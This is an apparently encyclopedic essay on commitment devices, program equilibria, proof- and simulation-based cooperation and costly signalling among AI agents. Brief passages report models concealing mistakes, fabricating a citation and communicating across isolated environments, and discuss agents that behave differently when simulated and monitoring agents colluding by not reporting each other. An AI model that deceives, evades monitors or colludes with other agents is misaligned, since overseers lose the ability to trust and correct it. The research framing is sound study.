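# Commitment devices and signalling among AI agents under partial observability

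## Commitment, signals, disclosure and what agents can see

Commitment devices and signals can make it safe for agents with conflicting interests to cooperate. A commitment device restricts what an agent can do later, while a signal gives others information about the agent that they could not observe directly. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, have analysed both since the 1950s, mostly with people, firms and states in mind. The same problems arise among AI agents, which are programs that use AI models to negotiate, buy, write code or carry out research with little supervision. Unlike a person, an AI agent can hand over its source code for inspection or run as a thousand identical copies. Other agents may still be unable to tell what it will do, and much of the theory changes when they can see only part of the agent.

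### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The usual model of the problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither knows the other's choice. Suppose that two purchasing agents, A and B, work for different firms, and that each holds price data the other could use. To cooperate is to send accurate data; to defect is to send stale data and keep the advantage. The payoffs, with A's first, are these:

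| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. Game theorists say that defection *dominates* cooperation. B faces the same numbers, so both defect and earn 1 each, although each would earn 3 if both cooperated.

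Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. An agent that switches to cooperation alone lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting alone. An equilibrium can therefore leave every agent worse off than mutual cooperation would, and one agent cannot fix this by cooperating alone.

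### How a binding promise changes the best reply

If A can bind itself before play in a way that B can see, the simplest promise is to cooperate unconditionally. B then gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so it defects. That leaves A with 0, less than the 1 it would have had without the promise.

A different promise works, in which A binds itself to cooperate if and only if B cooperates. This requires some mechanism that lets A's action depend on B's. A may move second, or both may give their instructions to a computer that works out the result. B now earns 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, because A would defect too. B's best reply is therefore to cooperate, and A also earns 3. The binding matters most after B has cooperated, when A could otherwise earn 5 by defecting. If A were free to do that, B would foresee it and defect from the start.

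A has fewer options after making the promise but earns more. An agent can thus gain by restricting its own choices, an idea that the economist Thomas Schelling made central to the study of bargaining. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) quotes his 1956 remark that a player "must commit himself to a conditional choice".

The condition is not always necessary. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. With suitable numbers, Chicken is the Prisoner's Dilemma with its two lowest payoffs exchanged. A driver who swerves alone gets 1, and a crash gives both drivers 0. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, gives the familiar example of a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car. The other driver can then get 1 by swerving or 0 by driving on, and so swerves. The committed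 driver gets 5, with an unconditional commitment that would be ruinous in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both drivers throw out their wheels, they crash, and people who worry about "commitment races" fear this kind of outcome. Leskelä cites Schelling's later work for the point that credible commitments can stabilise mutually beneficial agreements and also make threats more effective.

Both players can also make conditional promises. If A and B each promise to cooperate exactly when the other does, both promises are kept whether both players cooperate or both defect. Other pairs of promises can't both be kept, for instance when A promises to match B and B promises to do the opposite of A. In Bastianello and Ismail's model, if one outcome consistent with the promises is at least as good for every player as any other such outcome, the players get it. Otherwise they are in disagreement, and in the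 basic version of the model everyone receives the worst payoff in the game.

To apply the rule to the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose that A has promised to match. B then earns 3 by promising to match or to cooperate regardless, 1 by promising to defect regardless, and 0 by promising to do the opposite. B cannot earn more than 3, and by symmetry neither can A, so both promising to match is a Nash equilibrium of the enlarged game.

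Mutual defection remains an equilibrium too. Bastianello and Ismail prove that in any two-player game, conditional strategies can support every outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that guarantee is 1, which is also each player's payoff from mutual defection. With four or more players, every outcome of the game can be an equilibrium, including terrible ones, if disagreement brings the worst payoff. Conditional promises make cooperation possible, but they don't determine which equilibrium the agents reach.

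### Promises, talk, signals and evidence

Everyday language uses "signal" and "promise" loosely, and the differences matter for what the other agent should believe.

A commitment is a restriction on an agent's own future actions that it cannot easily undo. For example, a buyer who puts the payment in escrow, to be released on delivery, can no longer take the goods and keep the money. This is a conditional commitment because the payment depends on what the seller does.

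Cheap talk consists of messages that have no direct effect on payoffs, bind nobody and cannot be checked. If A tells B "I will cooperate" in the Prisoner's Dilemma, A still earns more by defecting. An agent that intended to defect would send the same message, so B learns nothing from it. Cheap talk can be more informative when agents' interests mostly coincide. For example, two agents that want to meet and only need to agree on a place have no reason to mislead each other.

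A costly signal is informative because it is harder for some types of agent to send than for others. Suppose a skilled programmer needs a week to prepare for a professional examination and an unskilled one needs a year. If passing brings a salary advantage worth three months' work, only skilled programmers will take the examination, and an employer can identify them by the certificate. If everyone needed a week, everyone would take it and the certificate would be uninformative. A costly signal doesn't restrict what the sender does afterwards, so a certified programmer has shown skill without promising to use it.

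Disclosure means revealing information that the receiver can verify, and selective disclosure reveals only part of it. For example, a borrower discloses selectively by letting a bank inspect one account while hiding a second. The bank can trust what it sees in the first account, but it still has to consider why the borrower chose to show that one.

To secure cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a commitment needs three properties. It must bind A, or A will defect to get the payoff of 5. B must be able to see it, because a promise B does not know about cannot affect B's choice. It must also depend on what B does, or B will exploit it. Some definitions already include part of this list. Leskelä, for example, defines commitment ability as an agent's capacity to give others a model of its future behaviour that matches its own model of itself, so a commitment that others cannot see would hardly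 count.

### What one agent can observe of another

The last two properties both depend on observation. B has to see A's commitment, and A, or the device that acts for A, has to see what B did. Partial observability means that an agent sees another's actions, strategy or private information incompletely or with error. A remedy for one of these kinds of ignorance may not help with another.

**Past actions** are the usual basis of reputation and of cooperation in repeated games. But an agent may observe only the result of an action. For example, A may receive bad data from B and be unable to tell whether B cheated or had a faulty source. Suppose A has bound itself to match B's action but reads that action correctly only with probability *q*. If B cooperates, it earns 3 when A reads it correctly and 0 otherwise, an average of 3*q*. If B defects, it earns 1 when A reads it correctly and 5 otherwise,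 an average of 5 − 4*q*. Cooperation is therefore better for B only if *q* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. Repetition gives errors more chances to do harm. Under the grim trigger strategy, an agent cooperates until it sees one defection and then defects forever. If it has a 1% chance of misreading each cooperative act as a defection, its cooperation with a partner that always cooperates has only about a 37% chance of lasting 100 rounds.

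An agent can also falsify its own record. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* describes six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, among them cases in which models concealed mistakes and fabricated a citation. Six incidents over six months do not establish how often such incidents occur, but they are enough to show that an agent's account of its own conduct is poor evidence of what it did.

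**The current strategy or code.** An agent's program determines what it will do next, at least in principle, whereas its past actions are only a guide. Program equilibrium, in which players submit programs that can read each other, relies on this. But an owner may keep the code secret, show an old version, or show the instructions without the model that interprets them. Even full access may not be enough to predict what the agent will do. Leskelä points out that early discussions of AI safety often assumed elegant designs that similar agents could inspect, while much recent progress has come from training in large environments, which can leave systems as opaque as brains. Biologists have the complete wiring diagram of the nematode *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, but still don't understand most of its workings.

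**An agent's costs and goals may be private.** Suppose B's developer penalises it by 3 points for every defection. B then earns 2 by defecting on a cooperator and −2 by defecting on a defector, so it does better to cooperate in either case. If A knows only the public payoffs, it will think B is likely to defect and may adopt safeguards it does not need. Mistaking a defector for a cooperator is more dangerous. An honest agent and one waiting to defect for a larger stake in the tenth round would both cooperate in the first nine. Leskelä expects AI agents to differ in competence, overall or in particular areas, and thinks the more able ones might manage to disguise their intentions.

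**Whether a commitment is in force.** An agent may know what another has promised but be unsure whether the promise still binds. In Chicken, a driver who seems to throw out the steering wheel may have thrown out a spare. A software agent's instructions may contain a rule that its operator can delete or that has already expired. Suppose B believes with probability *p* that A's matching promise is in force, and expects A to defect if it is not. B earns 3*p* on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates if *p* is above one third. With these payoffs, B can tolerate considerable doubt about whether the promise is in force, but much less about whether A will read its action correctly. Both thresholds depend on the payoffs in the table, and would rise if B lost more by cooperating when A defects.

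### Many agents on one platform

In a shared deployment, many agents run on one platform or model and can see and copy parts of one another's strategies. They might do so through common files, message logs or libraries of instructions. Some channels may exist against the designers' wishes. For example, the incidents in the Scripps News article include models that communicated across environments meant to be isolated.

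Reading a strategy and copying it have different effects. Suppose negotiating agents share a folder of notes, and one records a method that has worked: state your true price range, ask for the other side's, and end the negotiation if it does not answer. An agent that reads the note learns how to deal with its author. If it also adopts the method, it will behave differently towards every agent it meets, and the method will spread if it works well. A third agent might copy only the opening, giving a false range and leaving once it has the other side's true one. This agent is a mimic, meaning that it shows the signal of a cooperator and then defects.

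An agent can copy a page of instructions word for word without knowing why they work. It can also understand a commitment completely but be unable to copy it because it cannot afford the required deposit. Copying may also help agents understand each other. Leskelä suggests that agents with similar architectures could better understand each other's internal workings, and that this would matter if copies of agents, or of their components, became common. This is plausible but remains a conjecture about future systems.

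Large populations of agents on one platform already exist. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on the use of its Claude models in its own research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. A separate system reviewed activity afterwards, partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. These figures show that the population is large and that the operator has a wide view of what its agents do. They do not show that the agents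 could read or copy one another's strategies, so the case meets only half of the definition of a shared deployment.

Researchers disagree about what can support cooperation under such conditions. Some favor agents that read each other's code and act on what they find. Others favor costly signals and selective disclosure, which could work for agents whose code nobody can usefully read. A third group would enforce cooperation from outside the agents, through contracts that tie payments to conduct or mediators that act for the agents who delegate to them. Critics of all three approaches argue that the power to commit can itself cause conflict. These researchers disagree about whether another agent can verify a commitment, how much observation error a commitment can survive, what happens to cooperation once agents copy successful strategies and signals, and whether present AI agents keep their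 promises.

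## The case for agents that read each other's code

Researchers who want agents to read each other's code claim that two selfish agents that meet only once can both do best by cooperating, even without reputations or courts to enforce cooperation. In a program game, each player's only decision is which program to submit. That program chooses the player's action and can read the other player's program before it acts. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game.

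In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a commitment needs to be binding, visible to the other player, and conditional on who that player is. Submitting a program meets all three requirements, because the program acts in the player's place, the other side can see it, and it can read its opponent's code and treat different opponents differently. The condition is hard to write, however. If both programs contain the rule "cooperate if the other program cooperates", each has to determine what the other will do before it can act, so neither can go first.

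### A program that cooperates only with its copy

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, avoided the circle by comparing programs' texts instead of their actions. He started from John von Neumann's point, made in the 1940s, that a computer program is both a list of instructions and a file that another program can read. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

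Suppose A submits this program. If B submits the same text, both programs find a match and cooperate, and B earns 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects, and B earns 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. B cannot gain by submitting a different program, and by symmetry neither can A, so the two copies are a program equilibrium. Defection still dominates cooperation in the underlying game, but the argument for defecting depends on A's action staying the same whatever B chooses, and here A's action depends on B's program.

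Tennenholtz extended the idea to any number of players and any finite game. All players submit the same text, which assigns each of them a part. If one player's text differs, the other programs hold that player to the lowest payoff they can force on it, called its minimax value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this value is 1. No one gains by deviating from a plan that gives every player at least their minimax value, so every such plan is a program equilibrium. Results of this kind are known as folk theorems, after a similar result about repeated games. Tennenholtz's version needs only one round because the programs already contain the punishment.

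The weakness is that the programs compare text rather than behaviour. If B's programmer renames a variable or adds a space, B's program still follows the same rule as A's, cooperating with its own copy and defecting against everything else. But each program now detects a mismatch, so both defect, and each player's payoff falls from 3 to 1. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria extremely fragile because programmers from two different communities are unlikely to write the same text independently. An update would cause the same problem, because a corrected version of the program would defect against every copy of the old one. The method suits identical agents on one platform much better than agents from different developers.

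### Cooperation by proof

A more robust program would predict what the other program will do, however that program is written, for example by searching for a mathematical proof of what it will do. Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues studied such proof-searching programs in 2014, assuming the programs had unlimited time and memory. In 2019, Andrew Critch extended the central result to programs with limited resources. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) builds on both.

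The main example is DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It reads the opponent's code and searches all proofs of up to *k* characters for one showing that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

No opponent can exploit DUPOC if DUPOC's proof system proves only true statements. DUPOC cooperates only when it has found a proof that the opponent cooperates, so an opponent can earn 3, 1 or 0 against it, but never 5. Two DUPOCs that cooperate with each other are therefore in equilibrium.

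The two DUPOCs do cooperate if *k* is large enough, though this is much less obvious. The first needs a proof that the second will cooperate, but the second will cooperate only if it finds a proof that the first will, and so on. This regress seems to require an infinitely long proof, in which case both searches would fail and both programs would defect. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and academics over several talks, around 95% wrongly guessed that the programs would defect.

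The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a proof system can show that if a particular statement has a proof, then the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. The programs' code is enough to show this for the statement "both DUPOCs cooperate". If there is a short enough proof that both cooperate, each program will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true. Löb's theorem then guarantees that such a proof exists.

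The argument behind the theorem has four steps in this case.

1. Construct a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof, then both programs cooperate." Call it S. Mathematical logic has a standard method for building such sentences.
2. Suppose that S has a proof. The programs can then verify two things, namely S itself and the fact that S has a proof. Together these imply that both programs cooperate, so there is also a proof of cooperation.
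3. Programs that find a proof of cooperation cooperate. Hence, if S has a proof, both programs cooperate. But that is exactly what S asserts, so steps 2 and 3 amount to a proof of S.
4. S therefore has a proof, and by step 3 both programs cooperate.

The regress never starts, because a single sentence about itself replaces the endless series. If the programs have limited resources, however, the proofs in step 2 might become too long for them to find. Critch's bounded version of the theorem accounts for proof length. It requires the system to be able to verify that, for all large *k*, the statement is true if it has a proof within a certain length. This length may be much shorter than *k*, but it must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of *k*, which is roughly the number of digits in *k*. The statement then has a proof for every *k* above some threshold. Below the threshold, two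 DUPOCs may well defect because the proof is too long for their search limit.

DUPOC can cooperate with programs whose code differs from its own, including versions of itself in other programming languages and quite different programs that cooperate in a way it can verify. The result also holds with some randomness. Critch and colleagues describe a version that cooperates with probability *q* once it has proved that its opponent cooperates with at least that probability. With *q* at 0.95, two such programs both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

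But DUPOC defects against a program whose code is too tangled to analyse, even if that program would have cooperated. This gives developers a reason to write clear code, which Critch and colleagues count in DUPOC's favour. It also limits where the method applies. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

Search time is another obstacle, because it grows exponentially with the length of the proof when the programs go through all strings in alphabetical order. Critch and colleagues answer that the theorem doesn't depend on the search order, so the programs could try the known proof first and finish almost at once. They conjecture that two DUPOCs could run on an ordinary computer but leave this as an open problem.

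The most recent work makes the theory more rigorous but not much more practical. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) wrote out the theory in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. Duclaux and colleagues proved what the programs' searches would find rather than running them, which they describe as computationally impractical. Their work shows that AI systems can now help to settle how small, cleanly written programs behave towards each other. It is not evidence that anyone could do the same for a neural network, and they name closing that gap as a main task for the future.

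### When reading the code leads to defection

Critch and colleagues found cases in which agents cooperate less when they understand each other better. They studied four simple programs, each searching for a different proof. The last column gives the outcome when the program meets its own copy and *k* is large.

| Program | Rule | Outcome against its copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DUPOC | Defect unless there is a proof that the opponent cooperates | Both cooperate |
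| CUPOD | Cooperate unless there is a proof that the opponent defects | Both defect |
| CIMCIC | Cooperate only if there is a proof that "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates" | Both cooperate |
| DIMCID | Defect only if there is a proof that "if I cooperate, the opponent defects" | Both defect |

Two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems friendlier than DUPOC. It cooperates by default, and it never exploits anyone, because it defects only against opponents that are going to defect. The mutual defection follows from the same reasoning that makes two DUPOCs cooperate. If there is a proof that both defect, each finds it and defects. Since such a proof would make its own conclusion true, Löb's theorem implies that the proof exists.

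Whether two CUPODs cooperate depends on how much they can scrutinise each other. If *k* is only 10, they cooperate, because no useful proof fits into ten characters and both searches fail. With more time to study each other, they defect. Critch and colleagues draw the lesson that a human organisation that cooperates only because it doesn't understand its partner well should change its policy before the two inspect each other. It should adopt the rule "we cooperate once we know that they will". Two organisations that both follow this rule could then exchange inspection records and sign a joint statement that they will cooperate. The statement would need no enforcement, because each side's policy would make it true.

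Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of how DUPOC and CUPOD play against each other, though only for their own proof system. They designed the system so that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns DUPOC into CUPOD, so their two searches must either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CUPOD would defect even though DUPOC had proved that CUPOD would cooperate, which is impossible. Both searches therefore fail, so DUPOC defects by default and earns 5, while CUPOD cooperates by default and earns 0.

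Even specialists misjudge these cases. DIMCID is meant to protect itself from exploitation. Critch and colleagues present its game against a program that always cooperates as an easy exercise and give mutual cooperation as the answer. Duclaux and colleagues report that this answer is wrong. DIMCID searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, the opponent defects". Since this opponent never defects, the sentence is true only if DIMCID does not cooperate, so it amounts to "I defect". A proof of that would make DIMCID defect, so Löb's theorem applies, and for large *k* DIMCID exploits the cooperator.

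Some outcomes remain unknown, such as how DUPOC acts against a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD, defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. Against DUPOC, the program's search fails, so it cooperates. To cooperate in return, DUPOC would have to prove this within *k* characters. That means proving that a search of the same size fails, and such a proof may be longer than the search. Duclaux and colleagues show that whether DUPOC cooperates is tied to an unsolved problem in logic about the length of proofs. Since the outcome can be unknown even for programs of a dozen lines, developers can't assume that an agent built to reason about others will behave as intended.

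### Cooperation by simulation

A program can also learn what its opponent will do by running it. If both programs did only this, each simulation would start another, without end. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that avoids this by cooperating with a small probability *e* without simulating the opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's play against it and copies the opponent's action.

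When two such programs meet, each level of simulation has a chance *e* of being the last. Eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates without simulating its opponent. The program simulating it copies this move, the one above that does the same, and so on up to the real players, so both cooperate every time. They don't need the same code or even the same value of *e*. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. In his program, the earlier rounds take place only in simulation.

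A defector can exploit the small chance that A's program cooperates blindly. Suppose B always defects. With probability *e*, A's program cooperates without simulating B, and B earns 5. Otherwise it simulates B, finds that B defects, and defects too, so B earns 1. B's average is 5*e* + (1 − *e*), or 1 + 4*e*, which is 1.2 when *e* is 0.05. If B always cooperates, A's program always does too, and B earns 3. Always defecting is therefore worse for B as long as *e* is below one half.

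B has a better way to cheat, which is to defect only some of the time. Suppose B's program cooperates with probability *p* and makes a fresh random choice every time anyone runs it. A's program then cooperates with probability *x* = *e* + (1 − *e*)*p*. B earns 3*x* on average when it cooperates and 1 + 4*x* when it defects, so its overall average is

3*px* + (1 − *p*)(1 + 4*x*) = 1 + 4*e* + (3 − 5*e*)*p* − (1 − *e*)*p*².

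This equals 1 + 4*e* when *p* is 0 and 3 when *p* is 1, as before. In between, the curve bends downwards, so full cooperation is B's best choice only if the curve has not started to fall before *p* reaches 1. Its slope at *p* = 1 is (3 − 5*e*) − 2(1 − *e*) = 1 − 3*e*, which is zero or positive exactly when *e* is at most one third.

To see intuitively why the condition holds, suppose B usually cooperates but defects with a small probability. When B defects, A's program is almost certainly cooperating, so B gains 2. But B is equally likely to defect in the simulation, where A's program copies the defection with probability 1 − *e*, and B then loses 3. B therefore gains nothing from occasional defection if 3(1 − *e*) is at least 2, which again means *e* is at most one third. Occasional defection is harder to deter than constant defection because A's program is nearly always cooperating when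 B defects.

| *e* | B's payoff if it always defects | B's best chance of cooperating | B's payoff from that | Average simulations per program when two copies meet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1.20 | 100% | 3.00 | 19 |
| 0.20 | 1.80 | 100% | 3.00 | 4 |
| 1/3 | 2.33 | 100% | 3.00 | 2 |
| 0.40 | 2.60 | 83% | 3.02 | 1.5 |
| 0.50 | 3.00 | 50% | 3.13 | 1 |

A smaller *e* leaves less for a defector to exploit but requires more computation. The extra computation is modest for short programs, but running a large AI model 19 times for one decision could be expensive.

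Simulating an opponent does not require understanding its code, so a program can simulate a neural network that it could never prove anything about. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the "programs" could even be prompts that people write and language models interpret, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) evaluates language models in program games. The method assumes that the simulated opponent cannot distinguish simulation from real play. A program that could tell the difference would cooperate in every simulation and defect in real play, earning 5 each time A's program relied on a simulation.

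Oesterheld's program also has trouble with more than two players. If each of three programs simulates the other two, every simulation starts 2 − 2*e* new ones on average. With *e* at 0.05 that is 1.9, and the process may never end. Simulating one opponent, chosen at random, is not always enough. Cooper and colleagues give a game in which players 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3 points or keep 8 for themselves, while player 1 can only move 3 points from one of them to the other. If both give and player 1 moves nothing, everyone gets 6. If only player 2 keeps its 8 points, it gets 11. To make this unprofitable, player 1 must take 3 points from player 2 and player 3 must stop giving, which leaves player 2 with 5. So player 1 has to know who stopped giving first. If it simulates only player 2 and sees it keep the points, it can't tell whether player 2 defected first or is punishing player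 3.

Cooper and colleagues solve the problem with a list of random numbers that all the programs can read. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below *e* and treats the count as the number of rounds already played in an imaginary repeated game. If the count is zero, the program makes an opening move. Otherwise it works out the earlier rounds by simulating all the programs, itself included, on the list with some entries removed from the front. Each simulated program has a lower count than the program running it, so the process must end. A program's input doesn't reveal whether it is being simulated. With such a list, programs that simulate each other can support any payoffs that the players can jointly reach, provided that each player gets strictly more than its minimax value.

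The results are weaker without a shared list. Cooper and colleagues' programs still support more equilibria than Oesterheld's, and they still secure cooperation in the three-player example. But without the list, no programs that rely on simulation can support every equilibrium that Tennenholtz's brittle programs can. Exactly which equilibria they can support is still an open question.

### What conditional commitments can support

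These programs are all conditional commitments. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows what such commitments can achieve at best in two-player games. The paper replaces programs with abstract "devices". A device could be a lawyer, a contract or a newspaper advertisement, as long as it picks an action for its owner in response to the other player's device. The paper proves that for any finite two-player game, there is a single set of devices with which the players can reach, in equilibrium, every payoff combination that is an average over the game's outcomes, weighted by any probabilities, and gives each player at least its minimax value.

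The freedom to choose any probabilities makes their result stronger than Tennenholtz's, in which the players randomise independently. For example, two players might each choose whether to fight for a prize or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, neither gets anything. If a coin toss decides who gives way, each gets 5 on average. Players who randomise separately will sometimes both fight and sometimes both give way, so the most they can each expect on equal terms is 3.125.

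Kalai and colleagues' devices toss the coin without outside help. Each player names a joint plan, such as "one of us gives way, with equal chances", and submits a random number between 0 and 1. If both name the same plan, the devices add the two numbers, drop any whole part (so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3) and use what remains to pick the outcome. The result is fair as long as one player draws its number fairly, so neither can rig the toss. If the players name different plans, each falls back on the strategy that holds the other to its minimax value.

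The theorem rests on strong assumptions about the devices. Every pair of devices must lead to a definite outcome. If two shops both advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices fits both promises. Bastianello and Ismail treat such a clash as a disagreement, but Kalai and colleagues rule it out in advance by requiring each device to respond to the other device, not to the resulting action. Kalai and colleagues also let either player decline to commit, in which case the other player's device can't see what the uncommitted player chooses. Finally, they assume that each device responds correctly to the other and then binds its owner. They leave partly observable devices for future work and describe their own as mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life.

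Critch and colleagues defend assuming full visibility between two agents in a single meeting by arguing that standard game theory already assumes much of this visibility. Players in a Nash equilibrium each choose the best reply to what the other does, so in a one-off game each must somehow know what the other will do. If they can learn that much about each other, they may also be able to show each other a commitment and do better. This is a reasonable point about consistency, but expecting someone to defect takes far less knowledge than checking a program line by line. An agent would also need evidence that the code it reads is the code that will run. Private information raises further problems, and *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the approach to agents that can conditionally reveal their private information.

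### Too many equilibria

The main objection to these results is that they allow so many outcomes that they don't predict cooperation. Like Bastianello and Ismail's conditional promises, Kalai and colleagues' devices leave mutual defection as an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They even allow an equilibrium in which B always cooperates while A cooperates only a third of the time. A then earns about 4.33 on average, and B earns 1. B has no reason to refuse, because A's device would then defect and B would earn at most 1 anyway.

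Defenders have several replies. Kalai and colleagues accept that their equilibria require a lot of coordination, but suggest that ordinary talk can provide it. They imagine a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of blank contracts, where a contract takes effect only if both sign it. Without talking, the two would hardly ever pick the same contract, but after a conversation they probably would. Cheap talk helps here because the contract removes the temptation to cheat, so they mostly need to agree on which one to sign. It helps less when they want different contracts, as A and B would if one plan paid A 4.33 and another paid B the same. Critics who think that commitments cause conflict focus on cases like this.

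Another reply is to offer the players fewer devices. Kalai and colleagues mention the possibility of a set of devices that supports only efficient or fair outcomes. Xiong (2018), in *Commitment Design*, claims to prove that a suitable commitment protocol can always secure an efficient outcome, meaning one where no player could do better without another doing worse. Xiong describes the paper as preliminary and incomplete, so the claim needs some caution. Requiring efficiency would rule out mutual defection but not the lopsided plan, which is also efficient. Someone would also have to choose the protocol, and independent developers may not agree to let anyone do so.

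Another argument is that the bad equilibria are unstable. Suppose everyone submits a program that always defects, and a few players switch to DUPOC. They still earn 1 against defectors, so they lose nothing by switching, and they each earn 3 when they meet one another. Kalai and colleagues give an example with the same logic, in which each spouse in a divorce can hire either a tough lawyer or a flexible one who cooperates only with other flexible lawyers. Hiring the flexible lawyer is at least as good as any alternative whatever the other spouse does, and strictly better if the other spouse has hired one too.

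Duclaux and colleagues tested this idea in simulations. They worked out how eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD and programs that always cooperate or always defect, would play against each other. The equilibria fell into three groups: full cooperation, full defection and a mixture in which both players cooperated about 61% of the time. They then started populations with random shares of the eight programs and let the more successful ones become more common. Every population they sampled ended in full cooperation. DUPOC was the only program present in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player chose it with a probability of at least one ninth. They repeated the exercise with three other sets of programs. Every population reached full cooperation in two of the sets, and 97.5% did in the third.

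This is the best evidence so far that agents that can read each other's code need not get stuck in mutual defection. However, the researchers chose the short list of programs, included DUPOC on it, and let every program read the others perfectly. Duclaux and colleagues don't regard the result as good news, because they have in mind AI agents whose job is to check on one another. "Cooperation" between such agents means that neither reports the other's misconduct, so the cooperative equilibrium is bad for the people who rely on those checks.

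## The case for signals and selective disclosure

An agent can often deal safely with a partner whose code it cannot read if the partner can prove one or two relevant facts. A bank only needs to know whether a borrower is likely to repay, and supporters of signals and selective disclosure want AI agents to work in the same way. Programs that read each other expose all their code, including secrets a rival could use, whereas a signal or a verified fact exposes much less. However, it is difficult to find a signal or fact that an untrustworthy agent could not also produce.

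### A signal that only reliable agents can afford

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) analyses costly signals from job applicants whose ability employers cannot observe. In the model, education does not raise productivity, but it can distinguish able applicants because it is less costly for them.

To apply this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose that agents come in two types that look alike. A reliable agent cooperates with any partner that it expects to cooperate, while an opportunist always defects. B is reliable and has to decide whether to trust A. If B doesn't trust A, both defect and A earns 1. If B trusts A, A earns 3 if it is reliable and 5 if it is an opportunist. B's trust therefore raises a reliable agent's payoff by 2 and an opportunist's by 4. A signal separates the two types if sending it lowers a reliable agent's payoff by at most 2 and an opportunist's by at least 4.

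This is a harder test than the one in the job market, where a higher wage is worth the same to every applicant. Here the opportunist gains twice as much from trust, so a modest difference in cost is not enough. A fee that is the same for everyone cannot work at all:

| Fee | Reliable agent's payoff if it pays and B trusts it | Opportunist's payoff if it pays and B trusts it | Who gains by paying (payoff above 1) |
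| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | Both |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | Only opportunists |
| 4.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | Neither |

A fee of 3 would attract exactly the agents that B wants to avoid.

A longer relationship can help a fee keep out opportunists that defect at once, but not those that wait until the last round. Suppose the fee buys ten rounds of trust, which end early if A defects. A reliable agent gains 2 in each round, or 20 in total, and an opportunist that defects at once gains 4. A fee of 10 would keep that opportunist out. But a patient opportunist could cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, gaining 9 × 2 + 4 = 22, so it would pay any fee that a reliable agent would pay.

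The signal must therefore be harder for opportunists to send than for reliable agents. A long audit of an agent's past dealings might qualify, because a reliable agent only has to hand over its records while an opportunist has to forge them. If the audit lowers a reliable agent's payoff by 0.5 and an opportunist's by 4.5, the reliable agent takes it and ends up with 2.5. An opportunist would end up with 0.5, so it declines the audit and earns 1. The audit would be no harder for opportunists if they could copy a good record from someone else.

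Signals are also wasteful when enough agents are reliable that B would trust an unknown agent without one. If a share *r* of agents is reliable, B earns 3*r* on average by trusting an unknown agent and 1 by mutual defection, so it does better to trust everyone if *r* is above one third. Reliable agents would then earn 3 without any audit. But once B expects every reliable agent to take the audit, it will distrust those that don't, so reliable agents all have to take it and give up 0.5.

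### Talk between agents with overlapping interests

Every sender can use cheap talk without giving anything up, so it can't filter out opportunists in this way. It can still carry information if the sender and receiver want similar things. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a sender who knows something the receiver does not, and a receiver whose action affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth.

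For example, suppose an agent asks a scheduler for a share of a machine's computing time. The share the agent needs is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The scheduler wants to grant exactly that share, but the agent wants 0.1 more, and each prefers grants closer to its own ideal. If the scheduler believed exact figures, the agent would always add 0.1 to its true need, so exact figures are not credible.

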